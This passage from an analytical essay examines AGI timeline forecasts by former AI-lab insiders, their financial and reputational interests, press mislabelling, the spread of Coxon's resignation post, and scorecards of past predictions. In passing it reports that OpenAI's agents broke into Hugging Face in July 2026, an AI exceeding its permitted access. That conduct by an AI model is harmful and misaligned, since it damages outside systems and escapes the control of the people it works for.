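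Nvidia bought a stake in SSI in July 2026, reportedly for $5 billion. SSI expects the deal to give it ten times as much computing power within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Sutskever said the company now had research worth scaling up. Eight months earlier he had thought the missing idea might not need enormous computers, so he may now believe he has found all or part of it. Even if he does, it is unclear how much this has shortened his timeline.

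余 reports that Nvidia invested after a rare look at SSI's secret research and seems to have concluded that the progress was important. Hardly anyone else outside SSI has been able to check. But Nvidia also gained a customer that had mainly used Google's chips, and 余 says its deal with another start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, followed the same strategy. Because Nvidia backs several labs with different plans, it doesn't need any particular one to be right about AGI.

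In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might be close to showing its first product. Selling a product would mean giving up the company's original plan, but it would also let SSI survive a longer wait.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Investors valued it at $12 billion that July, and within months it was selling Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing models. The company has said it wants to build AI that works with people, rather than focus only on AI that works alone. This approach could make money whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045, so outsiders can't infer a date from the company's plans. Schulman, its chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and his signature is better evidence of his views than where he works.

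### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that depends on donations and grants. It mainly produces forecasts, and it has no shareholders who would profit if AGI came early.

Attention also helps a nonprofit by bringing in donors, recruits and invitations to speak to lawmakers. The group became famous for a scenario with a year in its title, and a scenario called *AI 2045* would probably have had far fewer readers. Kokotajlo also wants governments to restrict AI research. People who sincerely expect a catastrophe may honestly, and perhaps without noticing, prefer the earlier of two equally defensible dates because it makes others act sooner.

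### How the founders' interests affect their forecasts

These interests don't all favour early dates:

| Venture | Founder's forecast | What would help the venture |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness LP | Automated AI researcher by the end of 2027, superintelligence in 2028 | Other investors come to expect rapid progress after the fund has bought its shares |
| SSI | AI that learns as well as a person in 5–20 years from November 2025 | Bigger labs don't get there first, but investors don't have to wait too long |
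| Thinking Machines Lab | None implied by its plans | Businesses want AI that they can adapt and that works alongside their staff |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown | Donors and officials think AGI is urgent and trust the group's judgement |

Sutskever's case is the hardest to interpret. He has a commercial reason to expect the bigger labs' methods to stall, but he may also have started a company that does something different because he already thought they would stall. The facts fit both explanations. His arguments about how poorly models generalise therefore deserve to be judged on their merits, since his willingness to build a company on them shows little more than that he believes them.

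Aschenbrenner's July losses are the obvious example of a forecaster losing money through a mistake, but his mistake was borrowing too much. Market results have not yet shown whether his date for AGI is right, and he may have lost money because he was early about shares, even though he was roughly right about AI. His investors lost money too. Hedge fund managers usually keep a share of their investors' profits and don't repay their losses, which rewards bold bets more than accurate ones. He still risked his reputation and nearly lost the firm, so the episode is good evidence that he believed what he had written.

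The year 2025 was a better test of the AI Futures Project, because the evidence went against the date that had made it famous. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had slipped to the end of 2030. He and his colleagues announced the delay and admitted their model's mistakes, although nobody required them to publish a new forecast and doing so somewhat hurt their credibility. People who cared only about attention would have been unlikely to do this.

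The test was imperfect because news outlets covered the delay widely, so revising the forecast also brought attention, and AGI in 2030 is still early enough to worry donors. A move to 2045 would have hurt the group much more. Its return to 2027 in November 2026 suited its interests better, but that isn't a good reason to suspect the change, because forecasters with no stake in *AI 2027* had also been shortening their timelines that year.

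Kokotajlo could also change his mind more easily than Aschenbrenner. He could publish a later date in a blog post, while a fund manager who moved his forecast back might have to sell billions of dollars of shares, and would be wise to do so before disclosing the new date.

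## How the press uses the label "former OpenAI researcher"

Most people hear about these forecasts from news stories, which usually introduce the forecaster in a few words. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "former OpenAI researcher" in January. The radio station KLCC (2026) used the same words in September, 29 months after he left OpenAI. The label is accurate, but it leaves out what he did there, how long he stayed, when he left and whether his forecast draws on anything he saw there.

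### Four different jobs

A newspaper could call any of the people below a former OpenAI insider, and the first three former OpenAI researchers:

| Person | Work | Time in the job | Left | What they were best placed to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining | About three years in all, mostly at OpenAI | Anthropic, September 2026 | How much new training runs improved unreleased models |
| Aschenbrenner | Alignment | About a year | OpenAI, April 2024 | How well people could control the models of the time |
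| Kokotajlo | Policy and forecasting | Roughly one and a half to two years | OpenAI, April 2024 | What colleagues expected and how the company was preparing |
| Toner | Board member | About two years | OpenAI, November 2023 | What executives told the board |

Even the date Kokotajlo joined OpenAI is unclear. In its history of his forecasts, the AI Futures Project quotes him as saying that he joined in early 2022, then gives late 2022 in the next entry.

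Of the four, Coxon had the most recent knowledge and the job most relevant to judging the pace of progress. The Wall Street Journal's story, which To Vima reprinted, accurately described his work as training new models "by having them consume vast amounts of data". The reprint mentions in its sixth paragraph that he had moved from OpenAI earlier that year. Nolan was less careful, calling Coxon an engineer and dating his Tuesday post to Monday.

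The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called Jacob Coxon an "entry-level employee". He was new to Anthropic, but Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects there, including GPT-4o.

Readers can't tell from any of these descriptions where the speaker got the date, which matters most in judging a timeline. Coxon told the Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". That is more specific than anything in his posts, and he had been working on pretraining until that week. The Journal doesn't report whether he based it on unreleased results, on public progress or on the mood among colleagues, who he said now talked about "crunchtime" and the "endgame".

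The label can also make different people's knowledge seem interchangeable. When KLCC's host asked how the disaster in Coxon's warning might happen, the reporter turned to Kokotajlo, a sensible choice because he had written a detailed scenario. But a listener could easily have assumed that one former OpenAI researcher was explaining what another had seen. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before it released its first reasoning models, and he had never worked at Anthropic.

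### The January 2026 coverage

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model with later dates than its old one, and in early January several newspapers reported this as a retreat by Kokotajlo. The Guardian's story, whose opening appears in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, introduced him as a leading expert and former OpenAI employee who had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction that named five outlets. It lists these errors:

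| Error | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the group had been confident about 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with the new model's output at median settings | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians | Washington Post |
| Presenting results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

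To get the output at median settings, the forecasters set every number in the model to its median and run the model once. The result is neither a mode nor a true median. Suppose a forecast has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 10. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the model gives 4 years at median settings. But the chance that both stages take 2 years is only 36%, so the median total is 12 years. Real models are rarely this lopsided, but the two figures can still differ significantly, and the newspapers compared one of them with a mode.

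The last error in the table shows most clearly how the label can mislead. The group's website showed results from Lifland's settings by default, and four newspapers attributed them to Kokotajlo. Readers therefore saw an outside forecaster's dates under the name of a former OpenAI employee, and anyone who gave them extra weight because of the OpenAI connection was mistaken.

Several headlines also swapped one milestone for another. The new model forecasts when AI will automate coding and how fast it will improve afterwards, but Inc claimed in its headline that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In *AI 2027*, AI kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and that happens in 2030. TechCentral.ie moved the scenario's possible extinction to the mid-2030s.

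The Independent included Kokotajlo's own estimate of "around 2030", which was close to his median. However, it presented the post containing that estimate as his explanation of the new results. According to the group's history, he wrote the post in November, before the new model came out.

The forecasters had an obvious interest in downplaying their change of mind, but their history quotes public statements that anyone can check. They also accepted some of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. They did not mention that putting 2027 in the scenario's title was likely to make people think they were sure of the year.

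### The same number in October

On 12 October, months after the correction, Voss (2026) repeated the mistake in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. Voss reported as news that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, not seven. The 2034 figure matches the superintelligence date TechCentral.ie gave in January and probably came from Lifland's settings. Voss's article uses 2034 for AGI in the headline but for superintelligence in one paragraph. Voss also attributes the delay to slow progress and practical limits on scaling, although most of the new model's delay came from correcting the old one.

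By October the story was also out of date. Voss puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s, but Kokotajlo had been shortening his timelines since April, and by August his median forecast for an Automated Coder was in 2027. Four weeks after the article appeared, he and his colleagues shortened their timelines again. A reader who trusted the headline would have thought a well-known former insider was becoming less worried about the next few years, when he was becoming more worried.

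### How Coxon's post spread

Coxon's resignation reached far more people than any of the forecasts. According to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, his first post had nearly 76 million views overnight and over 115 million by the next day. It had passed 150 million when Fortune published a commentary on 10 September, and paddo counted 169 million three days later. Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI had drawn 6.1 million views, and a similar warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, about 1 million.

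These figures count how often X displayed a post, not how many people read it or agreed with it. paddo also counted 790,000 likes, about one for every 214 views. Lichtenberg (2026) treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but one person can view a post many times.

paddo thinks the post spread because senior colleagues confirmed it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* similarly describes the story as "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger backed Coxon. The timing fits, since Axios reported that the first replies from Anthropic staff came the same night. But nobody has shown how many of the 76 million overnight views followed Hubinger's reply, so the post may already have been spreading quickly without it.

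Gizmodo reports that Coxon told Wired it was "basically a question of timing". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had announced AGI the week before he resigned. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left. By September at least 71% opposed having one nearby. This opposition helps explain why the audience was hostile to AI companies, but it is a weaker explanation for why people worried about extinction, since much of it concerned electricity bills.

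### What a cascade does to the evidence

Lichtenberg's less flattering explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. This can happen with both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

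An information cascade is a related process in which people copy one another for sensible reasons. Suppose everyone has a private hunch about a claim, and each hunch is right 60% of the time. The first two people endorse the claim in public. A third person whose hunch is against it endorses it anyway, reasoning that two people probably know better than one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so ten thousand endorsements can contain no more information than the first two hunches.

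Senators and celebrities who shared Coxon's post without knowing anything about the labs could have been part of such a cascade. Hubinger and Marks could compare his account with what they and their colleagues believed, so they were not simply copying him. paddo prefers Mowshowitz's term for their replies, a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they already held once someone else makes it safer. If that term is right, each new speaker adds information, though only about opinion inside the lab, and the two replies from Anthropic staff are better evidence for Coxon's claim than 169 million views.

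### Was it a coordinated campaign?

Critics soon pointed to the timing. paddo reports that the Journal's exclusive appeared 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. The Daily Wire says the accounts belong to senior figures at Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. The Daily Wire adds that a fund advising Jaan Tallinn, a major Anthropic investor, had recommended grants to all three groups or their affiliates, including more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project since 2024. It concluded that the resignation was "an op" to bring in regulation that would help Anthropic.

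Coxon clearly arranged the story with the Journal in advance, which is ordinary practice. Under a press embargo, a source gives a reporter information early and the reporter agrees not to publish until a set time. This gives the reporter time to check the story and lets the source choose the day it appears. Companies do the same with new products, and paddo points out that Amodei's essay on slowing AI development also had a coordinated launch.

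Coxon may also have given campaigners advance notice. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, suspects that Coxon asked AI safety groups that morning to share the post, but offers no direct evidence. He calls the episode "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. Campaigners reposted quickly even though the account had hardly been active before, which makes it plausible that they knew beforehand, but they could also have found the post after reading the Journal's story. On Fox News, Coxon denied coordinating his resignation with any third party.

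The charge that Anthropic was behind it is much weaker. Groups that want the same policies often share donors, and a donor's stake in the company doesn't show that the company planned anything. Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the company is unlikely to have arranged that accusation to promote the sale. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, argues that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the industry would have a better image. It cites a pro-industry group whose marketers offered influencers $5,000 for a single TikTok video. This is a good argument that coordination can't explain the whole audience, but it doesn't rule out some coordination at the start.

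Coordination makes the evidence harder to weigh mainly because readers may double-count it. If Coxon's post, Kokotajlo's repost and the podcast were parts of one effort, a reader who came across all three got fewer independent opinions than it seemed. Coxon's admiration for *AI 2027*, which Gizmodo mentions, is another reason not to treat his views and Kokotajlo's as entirely separate.

### What a fair report would include

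A journalist could avoid most of these errors by including a few facts:

- the person's job at each lab, how long they did it and when they left
- the milestone they are forecasting, and whether the date is a median, a mode or the earliest they think plausible
- when they made the forecast, and what they last said about the same milestone
- whether they rely on public evidence, private information or colleagues' opinions
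- where they work now, and any financial stake in the outcome
- who has confirmed their account, and how those people would know

A newspaper can describe a forecaster more fully than "former OpenAI researcher" in a few sentences. In January 2026 it could have written: "Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on policy at OpenAI until April 2024 and now runs a forecasting nonprofit, gives AI a 50% chance of matching top experts at nearly all mental work by the end of 2030. Last April his date was 2028. He relies mainly on public data but also mentions private information he has not described."

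## How the forecasts have scored so far

Most of the former insiders' dates for AGI are still in the future, so nobody can score them. But Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner also made dozens of smaller predictions about chips, revenue, tests and agents, and the dates for many of those have passed.

| Forecast | What people can score now | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021) | Nearly everything | Little |
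| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Claims about 2025 and 2026 | Automated researchers in 2027, then superintelligence |
| Saunders's testimony (2024) | Very little | AGI by September 2027 |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Claims about 2025 and most of 2026 | Automated research and superintelligence |
| Hinton, Karpathy and Sutskever | Remarks about the models of the time | Dates from 2028 to 2045 |

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

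Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post has the longest record of the five. He wrote it a year before OpenAI hired him, so its successes owe nothing to inside information. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks out 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024 and grades each one:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
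| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions that were clearly right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, which is still impressive for a story written before ChatGPT. The reviewer also rated how hard each prediction was and found that Kokotajlo missed none of the easy ones.

Kokotajlo's clear hits include his forecast that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to pay back training costs within about a year. He wrote that by 2025 labs would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer before they answered. He also expected safety researchers to set up situations where a model could gain by treachery, and people to argue about what the results meant. For 2026 he predicted useful AI assistants, hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users and no visible effect on GDP. He put the actual number of users in the billions in an interview with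 Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

The misses are just as clear:

- He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse.
- He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split Americans into political camps, each with its own technology.
- He thought labs would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used coding, maths and web research instead, and, as Astral Codex Ten notes, AI had already beaten people at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted.
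- He imagined assistants that played video games with their users, and later admitted that he hadn't worked out how much this would cost.

Other graders would get slightly different totals. The reviewer counted "We don't see anything substantially bigger" among the best predictions for 2024, but Collier counted it as a miss because labs trained some bigger models that year. The reviewer marked a prediction of fading hype as wrong, but a reader thought it was exactly right. The reviewer spent only about an hour on the grades and relied mostly on intuition.

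Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was for the technology of 2021, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. When Collier asked how much this record should raise trust in his other forecasts, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years ahead but includes more technological changes, such as models that keep learning and an intelligence explosion, which he expects to be harder to predict.

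### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. For each quantity in the scenario, they compared its actual rate of change with the rate they had predicted. A score of 100% means the quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 50% means it changed half as fast. They averaged the scores within categories such as revenue or computation, then averaged the categories, and got about 65%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

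| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computation | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind |

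In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly later on.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, which is an obvious weakness. They decided which sentences counted as predictions, what counted as success and how to combine the scores, and these choices matter a lot. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computation. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain in a footnote that averaging all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

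Time horizons are an even better example. They grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error. A strict outside grader might well have used the graph, because that was the prediction the public received.

Even so, the two men do not seem to have graded themselves generously. They chose the weighting that gave the lower headline figure. They also compared AI's effect on research with their original estimates, although they now thought they had overstated that effect at the start of 2025. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project (2026) said this made the grade "arguably" too harsh. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, put reality only about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, compared with about two months at 65% of the pace.

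The group raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and gave a range of 70–90% in August. Some of the change may come from the grading, because Lifland and colleagues had dropped the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 computation figures. The test scores included the SWE-bench miss, so dropping them probably raised the estimate, while the computation figures had been mostly on pace. The August range is therefore not directly comparable with February's 65%.

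The story had also begun to differ from events. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and prioritizes computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened. OpenBrain has better security than any real lab and leads its American rivals by 3–9 months, while the real gap in late 2025 was about 0–2 months. The biggest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, although the forecasters suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. A reader pointed out that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about its models' alignment until something goes badly wrong.

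### Behind on most measures, ahead on one

Three months after that regrading, Lifland and colleagues announced that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. They put AI's speedup of overall progress at 1.7 times in November 2026, a level the scenario doesn't reach until about April 2027. This is consistent with the 65% and 75% grades because those average many measures over the whole period since April 2025, while the November figure is the latest value of a single measure.

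That explains only part of the difference, because AI's effect on research was already one of the graded categories. It had one of the worst scores in both February and August. METR's study of Anthropic then gave the forecasters much stronger evidence. Since METR dates the faster progress to October 2025, the August grade for this category was probably too low when they published it.

The November estimate could also be too high. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz reads the report as putting reality "several months ahead", but he relies on the same study, so his agreement isn't independent evidence. Test scores and time horizons will provide a check, because they should start catching up with the scenario in 2027 if AI is speeding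 up progress this much.

### *Situational Awareness* after two and a half years

Several readers have graded Aschenbrenner's essay. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three major predictions on track and one wrong in the middle of 2026, with two open and two too early to judge. Events since then have settled some points:

| Claim | By early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
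| AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025/26 | Well ahead on exams, less clear at work | Right on tests |
| AI beats PhDs at "raw problem-solving smarts" by 2025/26 | A mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Right, at least in maths |
| AI brings in more than $100 billion a year for big tech companies by 2025/26 | OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion together by July | Right for the industry, too early for one company |
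| Labs train models on a cluster costing over $100 billion by 2027/28 | The largest data centres are growing on trend | Open |
| Agents start to automate software engineering and other mental work widely by 2027/28 | AI writes most of the code at leading labs | Early for software, open for the rest |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | AI leads about a quarter of the work at Anthropic | Open |
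| Open-source models fall far behind | They are 3–6 months behind | Wrong |

**Revenue.** Aschenbrenner predicted revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leo do* (Harris 2026), a review for which Claude did most of the analysis, called this his "clearest miss" because the best figure at the time was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially with three months to go. By September, according to Todd, Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year. The prediction is still wrong if it meant a single company, but not by much.

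Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, or roughly half an order of magnitude, which is the rate Aschenbrenner assumed for training computation. In September 2024, the largest data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a standard AI chip. At the same pace, the largest would have the equivalent of nearly 5 million by the end of 2027.

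Aschenbrenner's argument depends on larger training runs, which larger data centers don't guarantee. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They were very unsure, because labs no longer publish these figures. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) called GPT-4.5 underwhelming and attributed most of the recent progress to what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling. If so, he was right about the capabilities but partly wrong about what would produce them.

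**Agents and automated research.** Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing, as reported by Infobae in October. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two figures reaches about 93% in December 2027, close to what Aschenbrenner's forecast requires. But the line rests on only two points, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimates, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

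Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI automating the research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Either way, the claim about researchers looks much stronger than it did in mid-2026, when *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marked it open because AI had not yet shown it could do research from start to finish.

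**Open-source models.** Aschenbrenner expected secret algorithms to give American labs a lasting lead. Chinese open models such as DeepSeek V4 stayed within months of the frontier and cost far less. Lifland and colleagues estimate a gap of about four months on one index, though they suspect the true gap is larger. This weakens his geopolitical forecast more than his date for AGI, which doesn't depend on keeping algorithms secret.

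Some of his less famous predictions also held up. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) credits him with predicting that models would soon master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and the best score reached 94.3%. He also identified electricity as the main constraint on data centres about six months before the consultancy Wood Mackenzie published its headline figures. This was useful to investors, but it isn't evidence for his AGI timeline, because the shortage would have been the same if AGI were 20 years away.

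### Saunders's deadline

Three years from Saunders's testimony is 17 September 2027. Nothing that happens by then can strictly prove him wrong, because he only called AGI "plausible" by that date. People can still check whether AGI exists by his definition, which requires systems that work on their own for long periods and do most jobs better than people:

| What exists by 17 September 2027 | Would it be AGI by his definition? |
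|---|---|
| A company announces that it has built AGI | Not on that evidence alone |
| A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | No, because research is only one kind of job |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Yes for mental work, but not necessarily for physical work |
| AI and robots that do most paid work better than people | Yes |

A reasonable grader might count TED-AI as AGI, since Saunders didn't mention robots to the senators. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so even these forecasters must give it a lower chance of arriving by September.

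The outcome in September 2027 could be strong evidence for Saunders's forecast but only weak evidence against it. Suppose Saunders gave AGI a 10% chance by that deadline and a sceptic gave it 1%. If AGI arrives by then, Saunders will have given the outcome ten times as much probability as the sceptic. If it doesn't, Saunders will have given the outcome 90% and the sceptic 99%, a much smaller relative difference.

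His 10% figure was for a potentially catastrophic system, and such a system may already exist. One of his examples was AI that carries out unprecedented cyberattacks, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in wasn't a catastrophe, so whether the agents count as potentially catastrophic depends on how much damage a grader thinks they could have done.

### Forecasts that failed or disappeared

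The predictions that people still discuss are a biased sample, because forecasters who were badly wrong get fewer interviews. Suppose 30 lab employees had each picked a year for AGI at random between 2021 and 2030. About three would have picked 2027. If AGI arrives that year, those three will seem to have had foresight, and few people will remember the other 27.

Some failed forecasts come from secondhand accounts. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now. Kokotajlo said he also knew "a few other people at OpenAI and Anthropic" who had expected it already. He didn't name them or give dates, so nobody can score their forecasts. The same problem applies to a former OpenAI engineer who, as Newport remembers it, thought in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. If Newport's memory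 is right, that forecast was wrong.

Hinton's best-known failed prediction, made while he worked at Google, is that AI would replace radiologists. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Bolt uses the mistake to argue against AI "doomerism" in general, but one prediction about one profession is too little evidence for that argument.

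Former insiders have also underestimated progress. Karpathy revised his low opinion of coding agents after about two months. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to later dates shortly before progress sped up. These mistakes get less attention because they don't fit the common view that insiders exaggerate.

Kokotajlo thinks people make too much of the early AGI dates that failed. He argues that the people who predicted them were far outnumbered by those who dismissed AGI as science fiction, and that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". He may be right about the field as a whole, but nobody has counted the forgotten predictions made inside the labs, and that count is needed to judge whether insiders have been reliable.

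### Did former insiders beat everyone else?

In his October 2026 review of the other groups, Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

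| Forecast | Made by | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
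| Leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a maths problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | A mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but even it underestimated revenue. Todd still calls it one of the most accurate forecasts. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in maths, which he predicted in July 2025. He used to run Google, so he loosely counts as a former insider, but he left years before the models that achieved this progress were built.

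Outsiders have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for that year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, but too high on SWE-bench, where they expected 88% and the best model got 81%. The larger errors in Todd's review come mainly from forecasts that reached into 2026, when progress sped up. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP or employment, and so far they have been right.

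Todd says he erred because, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of the year. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by December 2026 was twice what most people expected, and in October it looked on track. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a similar surprise. Its author had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, and now thinks they are around 20 times as long.

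Former insiders have made too few forecasts for a proper comparison. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are the only long, detailed ones published after leaving a lab that include many predictions already due, and most of *AI 2027*'s main authors had never worked at a lab. The individual predictions in the two forecasts aren't independent tests either, because faster progress in AI tends to raise test scores, revenue and time horizons together.

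On this small record, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner have beaten the superforecasters and the typical AI researcher, but they haven't clearly beaten outsiders who trusted the same public trends. Karpathy and Sutskever had more research experience at OpenAI than Kokotajlo or Aschenbrenner, but they expected less progress from the trends and have done worse. So far, accuracy has depended more on whether forecasters expected the trends to continue than on where they used to work.

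Forecasts based on public trends can also be wrong. Before 2021 Cotra, then an outside researcher, predicted the growth in spending on AI computation fairly well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy gains. Someone working on a lab's best models might have noticed the mistake. Yet Kokotajlo had not joined OpenAI when he drew on her work for his 2021 post, and his median forecast was already 2029.
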